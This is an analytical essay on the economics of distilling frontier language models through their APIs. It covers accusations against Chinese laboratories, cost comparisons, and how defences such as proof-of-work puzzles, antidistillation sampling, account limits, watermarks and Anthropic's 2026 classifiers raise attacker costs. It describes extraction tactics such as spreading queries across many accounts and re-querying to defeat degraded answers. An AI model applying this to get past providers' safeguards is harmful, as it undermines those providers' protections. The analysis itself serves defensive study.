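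These companies almost certainly didn't pay list prices, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. They went through resellers, who may have charged higher or lower prices. The three agencies say in their joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026 that the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. A subscription covers usage up to some limit for a flat monthly fee. If a $200 subscription allows usage that would cost $2,000 through the API, a heavy user pays a tenth of the list price. Anthropic also says resellers used stolen payment cards and API keys, in which case someone else paid part of the bill.

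Being caught could cost a company far more than the fees. China's Ministry of Commerce complained in July that US officials were threatening investigations and sanctions. Gordon reports that investors valued Moonshot at over $20 billion. A 1% chance of losing a twentieth of that value is an expected loss of $10 million, which equals the highest estimate for the February campaigns.

### Disagreement about what the responses contributed

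The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI model development. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation.

DeepSeek's researchers had stated that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. API fees would have added little to it unless the volume was enormous. In late 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $10 per million output tokens, so DeepSeek would have had to buy 560 billion tokens to double the figure. Ten billion tokens would have added $100,000, or less than 2%. Commissioning equivalent data from experts would have cost far more, and that cost is a better measure of what distillation might have saved. The agencies estimate neither the API fees nor the cost of expert data.

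The agencies' list of the models that DeepSeek used also conflicts with the models' release dates. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled to train them include Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in May, August and September 2025, too late to have contributed to the original V3 or R1. The agencies may mean the updated versions that DeepSeek later released under the same names, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period the agencies give, which ends in mid-2025.

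Lambert and Millidge argue that distillation matters mainly at the start of post-training, the stages that turn a pre-trained model into a useful one. The developer first fine-tunes the model on good responses, often from another model. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to success more likely. Millidge says the big gains in ability come from this second stage. Lambert says its share of the final performance has grown considerably and that distillation is becoming less important.

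Reinforcement learning of this kind needs the student model's own attempts, and a laboratory can't replace them with another model's outputs. A perfect solution from Claude doesn't show which mistakes the student tends to make or which of the student's approaches work. According to Lambert, generating these attempts takes up most of the computing in this stage.

Reinforcement learning requires the student to succeed occasionally. If it solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, 64 attempts have a 6% chance of including a success, and without one there is nothing to reinforce. If distillation raises its success rate to one in ten, the chance is 99.9%. So a small amount of distilled data can make later training possible without accounting for much of the final performance. Millidge says that such data is useful but not essential, since DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning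 alone. That version was slightly odd, and its training was less efficient.

Anthropic is less dismissive, saying its own research found that distillation can considerably improve coding, agentic work and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic has a commercial interest in treating distillation as a serious threat, while Lambert has developed open models and Millidge's company distils from other models. A controlled test would train the same starting model with and without Claude's responses, then apply the same reinforcement learning to both. Without one, it's hard to say how much of the initial advantage remains after reinforcement learning.

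The agencies and Lambert disagree most about Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on July 16, 2026. Moonshot described K3 as competitive with Claude Fable 5, then the most capable widely available model. The agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because there wasn't enough time.

Release dates support Lambert's argument. Counting back from the figures for later models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Fable 5's first release around June 9. After the US Commerce Department restricted the model on June 12, Anthropic disabled access worldwide until July 1. That left about three days in June and two weeks in July to query it. Two weeks is enough to collect millions of responses, as DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges show, but very little time to retrain and test a model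 with 2.7 trillion parameters.

Anthropic's September report doesn't support the agencies' claim either. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently Zhipu's, and says that the requests Moonshot forwarded during one ten-day period went overwhelmingly to Opus. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but based on the public evidence, Opus is a much more likely teacher for K3 than Fable 5.

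**Responses to the accusations.** None of the three laboratories accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba didn't immediately answer Reuters in June. DeepSeek's researchers had earlier denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that their web data contained text generated by such models. The commentator She Zongming (佘宗明) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) that Moonshot attributed K3's progress to new architecture.

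In July the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked evidence and ignored how little time had passed between the American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). It added that many US companies distil Chinese models. When the agencies published their advisory in September, China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

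She Zongming argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October, after American companies had tightened their defences, disproves the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. The model is some evidence against the strongest version of that idea. But Moonshot could still have trained it on responses collected earlier in the year, so it doesn't show what Moonshot could do without such responses.

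### The price of doing without the frontier model

A laboratory can replace bought responses with correct solutions from its own model, provided that a program can check them. If one attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a correct solution costs $c/p$ on average. If the frontier model charges $f$ per response and is right with probability $q$, a correct response from it costs $f/q$. Before counting the risk of detection, buying is cheaper when

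$$\frac{f}{q} < \frac{c}{p}.$$

Suppose that one attempt by the laboratory's own model takes 10,000 tokens and costs 0.87 cents, based on DeepSeek V4's API price, and that a frontier response costs 25 cents and is always right. Generating a correct solution and buying one cost the same if the laboratory's model succeeds on $p = 3.5\%$ of attempts. If it succeeds on one attempt in ten, a correct solution costs 8.7 cents on average. If it succeeds on one in 1,000, the cost is $8.70, which is 35 times the price of the frontier response but much less than $100 for an expert. An expert might still be worth paying where the model never succeeds or no program can check the answer.

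Reinforcement learning costs more than collecting solutions once, because the model has to make new attempts as it improves. With 50,000 tasks, 64 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model would generate 32 billion tokens, which would cost about $28,000 at DeepSeek V4's price. Adjusting the model, repeating failed runs and building the tasks all add to that. At $20 per task, the tasks alone would cost $1 million. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing cost of R1's post-training at $294,000, not including the cost of V3, the model R1 was built from.

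Computing power may be a tighter constraint than money. Lambert points out that API access gives laboratories more computing power, and that Chinese laboratories can get this access more easily than restricted chips. Claude generates its responses on Anthropic's hardware, so a company with spare cash but too few graphics cards might pay 25 cents for a response that it could in principle produce for 9 cents.

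Getting training data from human experts instead of a model is slower in China than in the United States. Interconnected reports that China has no full equivalent of the data vendors Scale or Mercor, and that one laboratory tried local vendors and found the quality poor. Interconnected and Millidge both suggest that a local data industry could develop if there were demand for it. In that case, losing access to American models would raise costs temporarily, especially for start-ups, but would not stop development.

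**Open-weight teachers.** The strongest competition for a closed model's responses comes from models that anyone can download. By Raschka's calculation, the best of these on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The table shows what it costs to buy responses at list prices from July (DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Fable 5) and October (the other two). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the October prices. Four billion tokens is about what it takes to distil R1, and 20 billion is the size of the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on.

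| Teacher | Open weights? | Per million output tokens | 4 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Yes | $0.87 | $3,480 | $17,400 |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | $4.40 | $17,600 | $88,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | $10 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | $20 | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | $50 | $200,000 | $1 million |

An open-weight teacher has advantages besides price. Its owner can't cut off someone who has downloaded it, and if the licence permits training on its outputs, $R$ is close to zero. It shows its whole reasoning trace, and it can give the probability of every possible next token, much as a soft label gives the probability of every class for an image. The student can therefore write a response and have the teacher score each token. As in reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own attempts, but it gets far more detailed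 feedback than a single pass or fail. The APIs of the leading closed models don't return enough information for this kind of training.

The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert says the developers of Olmo and OpenThoughts, two projects that publish their training data, found it very hard to switch to the strongest available teachers, and that a smaller model often worked better. American companies also use Chinese models as teachers. Gordon reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling.

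Open-weight models may have gained some of their abilities from closed ones. If Moonshot did learn from Claude, anyone who trains on Kimi's responses benefits from that without querying Claude. This makes the open-weight teacher a better alternative for everyone else, but it also means the 93-day gap might widen if closed models became impossible to distil.

### Which responses are worth buying

A frontier model's responses are rarely worth an unauthorised campaign to collect them for everyday conversation, school mathematics or routine programming. Open-weight models already do these things well, and a laboratory's own model usually succeeds at them often enough to improve through reinforcement learning. The extra responses may not help at all, as Liu and colleagues found when they trained copies on up to 10,000 answers to mostly ordinary chatbot requests.

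A frontier model's responses are worth most for a new ability that open-weight models lack and at which the laboratory's own model almost always fails. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a test of physics problems on which American laboratories are far ahead. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 such problems. The frontier model's responses would cost $2,500 at 25 cents each. Generating as many correct solutions with the laboratory's own model would cost $87,000 if one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, and experts would charge $1 million at $100 per solution. Obtaining the problems would probably cost more than the frontier model's responses.

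Long agentic tasks can justify buying responses for a similar reason. A student that makes one mistake in the first few steps may never finish, so its success rate stays close to zero even if it can do most of the steps separately. The decision is harder for tasks that no program can check, such as legal analysis. The laboratory can't cheaply filter its own attempts, which makes good responses more valuable, but it also can't cheaply check whether the frontier model's responses are right.

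The API price has little effect on any of these decisions. A million responses of 10,000 tokens cost $200,000 from Claude Opus 5.5 and $100,000 from Kimi K3.1 Pro. For a company that could lose $10 million by being caught, the $100,000 difference hardly matters. Claude's better responses have to be worth over $10 million more to the company than Kimi's. If the gap stays at about three months, most of that value has to come from having the ability three months sooner.

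## How defences change the attacker's costs

A provider has little control over what an attacker pays for photographs, prompts or graphics cards. It has more control over the fee per call ($f$), the number of calls an attacker needs or can make ($Q$), and the expected loss from detection ($R$). Researchers usually classify defences by technique rather than by which of these quantities they change. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, distinguish active defences, which alter the answers, from passive ones, which shorten the answers or look for suspicious queries, and reactive ones, which help an owner prove a theft afterwards. Classifying defences by quantity makes it easier to tell whether one would push an attacker towards the best alternative. It also shows the burden that most defences place on ordinary customers.

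### Making each call more expensive

The simplest defence is to raise the price, but that also gives heavy users more reason to copy the model. The fee for the sentiment classifier would have to rise 33-fold, to 3.3 cents per text, before an attacker would buy human labels instead. At that price, a customer with a million texts would pay $33,000 instead of $1,000.

Dziedzic and colleagues propose requiring computing work from customers instead of money, and more of it from suspicious users. Before releasing an answer, the provider sends the customer's computer a puzzle. The computer must find a string of characters to add to the provider's own string so that a standard hash function turns the combination into a binary number starting with $k$ zeros. This can only be done by trial and error and takes $2^k$ attempts on average, while the provider can check a solution with a single calculation.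 Each additional zero doubles the work, so seven more multiply it by 128.

The provider sets the difficulty of the puzzles by estimating how much the model's answers reveal about its training data. It trains several models on that data and has them vote on each query. If nearly all of them predict the same class, the answer reveals little, and if they split, it reveals more. The provider keeps a running total for each account and sets harder puzzles as the total grows, using ordinary customers' totals as a reference. In tests with four datasets and eight attacks, attackers' totals grew up to seven times as fast as those of ordinary users. The puzzles multiplied the computation needed for an attack by up to 100, and for ordinary use by less than two.

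A hundredfold increase in computing cost can still be a small sum. If sending 50,000 queries normally takes a rented processor ten hours at 5 cents an hour, the puzzles would raise the cost from 50 cents to $50, or about 0.1 cents per call. That would double the effective price of a call to the sentiment classifier to 0.2 cents, still far below 3.3 cents. The delay may matter more, because 1,000 hours of work would keep one processor busy for six weeks.

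The ordinary users in these tests sent inputs drawn at random from the kind of data the model was built for. A hospital with an unusual scanner might look more like an attacker and get harder puzzles. An attacker with good in-distribution data sends much the same inputs as a customer, so both should need about the same computing to solve the puzzles. The defence therefore works best against attackers with poor inputs, who already need the most calls. The provider also gets no revenue from the extra computing, whereas it would from a higher fee.

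### Making more calls necessary

A provider can also return less information per call. Withholding probabilities did little to protect logistic regressions or the models that Krishna and colleagues copied, but a provider can remove or alter more in a large language model's written responses.

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of changing a model's responses before customers see them. The attacker sent 10,000 prompts, once each, to Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the responses. Three defences used another model to paraphrase the responses, with varying degrees of freedom. Three more replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the responses with plausible wrong ones. Two cut responses off after 512 or 1,024 tokens, and one removed the reasoning and returned only the final answer.

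The table gives the strongest version of each defence. MATH-500 consists of competition mathematics and HumanEval+ of short Python programs, while MT-Bench scores conversation out of ten. The last column shows how well the victim's altered responses, which customers would get, did in mathematics. It is calculated from the losses that Jiang reports.

| Defence | Copy, MATH-500 (%) | Copy, HumanEval+ (%) | Copy, MT-Bench | Victim, MATH-500 (%) |
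|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72.2 |
| 30% wrong responses | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that had a large effect, and only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that programs are different because the code contains the logic of the solution. The other defences mostly hurt customers. When 30% of responses were wrong, the copy lost about one point in mathematics, while customers lost 18 points.

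The victim's fall to 12.6% is strange, though, because hiding the working shouldn't make a correct final answer wrong. Perhaps removing the working often lost or garbled the answer too. If so, the copy was trained on bad answers, and its 31.4% is weaker evidence about the value of reasoning. The ten experiments also don't include the student before training, so it's unclear how much it had to learn. Jiang reports, however, that the copy trained without reasoning was much worse at mathematics than the original student. An attacker would have done better to throw those answers away, and more calls of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

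Jiang tested one pair of related models and an attacker who did not adapt, so Jiang regards the measured protection as an upper limit.

Savani and colleagues introduced antidistillation sampling in 2025. As the model writes, the provider favours tokens that it estimates would harm a copy trained on them. At one strength setting, this lowered the original model's accuracy on school mathematics by about 20% and the copy's by about 40%, which looks favourable to the provider.

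Libon and colleagues point out that this result assumed one call per problem. They kept the same problems, raised the query budget, and let the attacker ask again when an answer was wrong. At the three mildest of the five defence strengths, a query budget of twice the data budget brought the copy's accuracy nearly back to the level reached with ordinary responses. At those strengths, the defence roughly doubled the attacker's query fees.

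How much the extra calls add to the total depends on what else the attacker has to buy. At the earlier prices of $1 per problem and 1 cent per call, doubling the calls raises the total by 1%. If a call costs 25 cents, the increase is 20%. The attacker may need fewer than twice as many calls, since simple processing of the collected text recovered part of the accuracy without further calls. But the attacker in the experiment had the correct answers to check against. Where nobody knows the answer in advance, identifying which responses to replace would cost extra.

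Libon and colleagues also propose a way to choose how many calls a test should allow. A defence that degrades everyone's answers makes honest customers ask again too, and there is no reason to assume that an attacker would give up sooner than they do. The matched-utility budget is therefore the number of problems multiplied by the average number of calls that a customer needs to get a correct answer:

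$$Q = D \times \text{average calls per correct answer}.$$

Suppose that the defence leaves half the problems unaffected and lowers the chance of a correct answer to 40% on the rest. Overall accuracy is 70%. The first half takes one call per problem and the second half takes 2.5 on average, so a customer needs 1.75 calls per problem, and a fair test gives the attacker $1.75D$. (Dividing 1 by the overall accuracy would give only 1.43, because it overlooks how many attempts the hard problems take.)

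At the stronger settings that Libon and colleagues considered usable, where the victim model still got at least 70% of answers right, this budget also brought the copy close to full accuracy. They interpolated that result from the budgets they tested and left out problems that took more than 16 attempts, so the true matched budget is somewhat larger. If the result holds more widely, a defence of this type raises an honest customer's bill by about as much as an attacker's.

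**Expensive inputs.** Wrong answers do more damage to an attacker who has to pay for inputs and can't tell which answers are wrong. The attacker copying the medical classifier needed 31,250 scans because 10% of the answers were wrong. If the provider raised the error rate to 20%, the attacker would need 55,556. At $2.50 for each scan and call, plus $20,000 for the risk of detection, copying would cost about $159,000. Buying 20,000 scans and hiring specialists to label them would be cheaper, at $140,000. But hospitals would also get twice as many wrong readings, which no provider of a medical model could accept. Falsifying only the answers the model is unsure about, as Shafran and colleagues did in their experiment, reduces this harm but doesn't remove it.

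*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence meant to avoid harming customers at all. A language model's response depends partly on random numbers, which the provider normally draws afresh for every call. Here, the provider instead derives them from the meaning of the query and the number of similar queries the account has already sent. Someone with one account still gets varied responses of the usual quality. But if 100 accounts each send a similar query for the first time, the provider uses the same random numbers for all 100 responses, so the responses tend to resemble one another.

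In the simplest version, which has no prompts, every account gets the same responses. An attacker who makes 1,000 calls on each of 100 accounts pays for 100,000 responses but gets only 1,000 different ones, so each useful response costs 100 times the fee. According to the paper's theory, the gap between a copy's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$, where $K$ is the number of accounts and $T$ is the number of calls on each. Here it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so with 100 accounts the gap is ten times as large. With real prompts, the protection depends on how similar the prompts are. In experiments, the defence made copies worse at mathematics, programming and image generation. Honest users might notice a difference if they and their colleagues ask the same question from separate accounts to get independent opinions.

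### Limiting the number of calls

Rate limits and account checks cap how many calls each customer can make. If an attacker can open more accounts, the cap raises the cost of calls instead of limiting their total number. An account that costs $b$ to set up and lasts for $n$ calls adds $b/n$ to the cost of each call.

The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. If an account costs $20 to set up (an invented figure), that adds 3 cents to each exchange. Closing accounts after a tenth as many exchanges would raise the added cost to 30 cents, more than the 25 cents assumed earlier for a long response. How quickly a provider detects these accounts can therefore affect the attacker's costs more than the list price does. But for a small classifier that takes 5,000 calls to copy, a usage cap low enough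 to hinder the attacker would also stop many ordinary customers.

As Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee, AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against "facilitating easy access to their products". The trade-off is worst for customers who are new or hard to verify. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* reports tighter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. Monitoring could also affect legitimate users, because a researcher's large test of a model could resemble part of an attack. The same article describes the telltale pattern as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, with each request looking harmless on its own.

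### Raising the expected loss

Contract terms don't raise the cost of a successful, undetected copy, but they do raise $R$, because a breach gives the provider grounds to close accounts or sue. The same 16 million exchanges breached Anthropic's terms of service and its regional restrictions. The cost of a breach depends on whether the provider can find the copier, prove what happened and enforce a judgment. A threatened $10 million lawsuit adds $1 million to $R$ if the provider has a 10% chance of collecting, and nothing if it cannot collect.

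Watermarks are meant to make copying easier to prove. An owner can train a model to give unusual answers to secret inputs, then test whether a suspected copy gives the same answers. For text, the provider can build a faint statistical pattern into the model's choice of words. Diao and colleagues cite 2024 work by Sander and colleagues, who detected such a pattern in a student model even when only a small fraction of its training text carried it.

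If a mark raised the chance of a loss in the sentiment example from 5% to 50%, $R$ would rise from $500 to $5,000. That is more than the human labels cost, so copying would be the worse choice even if API calls were free. But Dziedzic and colleagues note that these methods require partial or full access to the suspected copy. A company that sells the copy gives the owner that access. $R$ hardly changes for a company that uses the copy privately, or only to prepare other attacks, because the owner gets no access to it.

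These measures affect customers less than wrong answers or strict limits do, although most text watermarks slightly change the model's choice of words for everyone. The owner pays for lawyers and investigators. An innocent developer could also face an accusation after training on web pages that happen to contain watermarked text.

Terms that forbid training on a model's outputs can also raise the cost of the alternative to copying. A builder who labels reviews with a general language model may be breaching its provider's terms, in which case the cost of those cheap labels should include the expected loss from the breach.

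### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

A provider can combine all of these measures. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its defences cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in reasoning tokens extracted.

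*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes three layers of defence, mainly intended to protect Claude's full reasoning traces. The first restricts which accounts and models can reuse reasoning from earlier in a conversation. The second is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to obtain protected reasoning. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%. The third penalises repeated attempts by tightening usage limits and charging for blocked requests. Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases within two hours of the start of an attack.

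The 10- to 100-fold figure measures the data taken, not the quality of the models trained on it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the figure comes from Anthropic's own estimates, and that Anthropic hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the whole set of defences. The estimates can't include distillers Anthropic didn't notice.

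The copies probably lose much less quality than the data totals suggest, because distillers can still collect final answers and summaries of the reasoning. In a test that 许 reports, Anthropic trained one model on complete reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summarised ones. The first solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and the second solved 71.8%. The 8.6-point loss is substantial and suggests that Jiang's finding about short Python programs doesn't extend to longer programming work. But a copy that solves 71.8% of the tasks could still be well worth having, depending on how many the starting model could solve without training on Claude's responses.

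Defences can also restrict legitimate developers. Software that holds a long conversation with Claude sends the earlier reasoning back with each request so the model can continue from it. *Preserved thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that newer models can use this reasoning only if nothing before it has changed. A program that updates the date in its standing instructions, shortens old results to save tokens or adds a tool partway through can get an error or lose the reasoning. The rule applies by default to accounts created since August 31, 2026. A program that switches to a cheaper model for part of a conversation may also lose the stronger model's reasoning for those turns. Developers who only add to the end of a conversation, or who use Anthropic's own tools, don't have to change anything.

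Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests if the safeguard responsible has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a developer who sends a million requests would have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked. If each contains 5,000 tokens at $5 per million, those 1,000 requests cost $25, which is probably less than the interruptions would cost the developer.

Refusing distillers' traffic also costs Anthropic money. According to 许, the company says it has forgone meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. At Claude Sonnet's list prices, each trillion tokens would bring in $5.4 million if 80% were input, although Anthropic saves the cost of generating the responses. A provider that doesn't block distillers keeps them as customers, at least until their models start to compete with its own.

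### The price of a usable answer

To compare defences with each other, an assessor can convert them into a price per usable answer. If a fraction $u$ of the answers is usable, the attacker pays

$$f_{\text{eff}} = \frac{f + g + b/n}{u},$$

where $g$ is the cost of any extra work per call, such as solving a puzzle, and $b/n$ is the cost of accounts per call. Take a response that costs 25 cents, with no puzzles and 3 cents per call for accounts. If a defence makes half of the responses unusable, each usable one costs (25 + 3) ÷ 0.5 = 56 cents, a little over twice the list price.

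Copying is no longer profitable when this effective price exceeds the break-even fee. The table shows how far defences would have to raise the price in the cases worked out earlier. The break-even fees allow for the risk of detection for the three classifiers but not for the language models.

| Victim | Fee per call | Best alternative | Break-even fee | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier | $0.001 | Labels from gpt-5.4-nano | below zero | none |
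| Sentiment classifier | $0.001 | Human labels | $0.033 | 33-fold |
| Medical classifier | $0.50 | Specialists | $1.84 | 3.7-fold |
| Loan repayment model | $1 | Making loans | $22.50 | 22.5-fold |
| Leading language model | $0.25 | Equally useful responses from Kimi K3.1 Pro | $0.10 | none |
| Leading language model | $0.25 | Own model, right once in 1,000 attempts | $8.70 | 35-fold |
| Leading language model | $0.25 | Human experts | $100 | 400-fold |

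A defence that doubles the price wouldn't change the attacker's decision in any row. In two rows copying is already the worse choice, and in the others the alternative costs more than twice as much as copying. The medical classifier is closest to the point where the decision would change, and a few moderate measures together might be enough to change it. In general, a defence that multiplies the price by $m$ affects the decision only if the break-even fee lies between $f$ and $mf$.

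Anthropic's defences raise the attacker's costs by a different range. If distillers spent as much as before but obtained a tenth of the reasoning, a 25-cent response with its full trace would now effectively cost $2.50. If they obtained a hundredth, it would cost $25. A correct solution from the laboratory's own model costs $8.70, so the trace would still be cheaper in the first case but not in the second. Both prices are well below the $100 for an expert. Distillers may also have spent less once the defences took effect, which would make the true increase smaller. These prices apply only to full traces, so a laboratory that can make do with answers and summaries pays far less.

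The table also assumes that no other provider sells equally good responses. 许 reports Anthropic's warning that distillers can move to models with weaker protection. If a rival's model has no such defences, is as useful as a teacher and costs 30 cents per response, the break-even fee for querying Claude is about 30 cents per response, however much Anthropic spends on raising its effective price.
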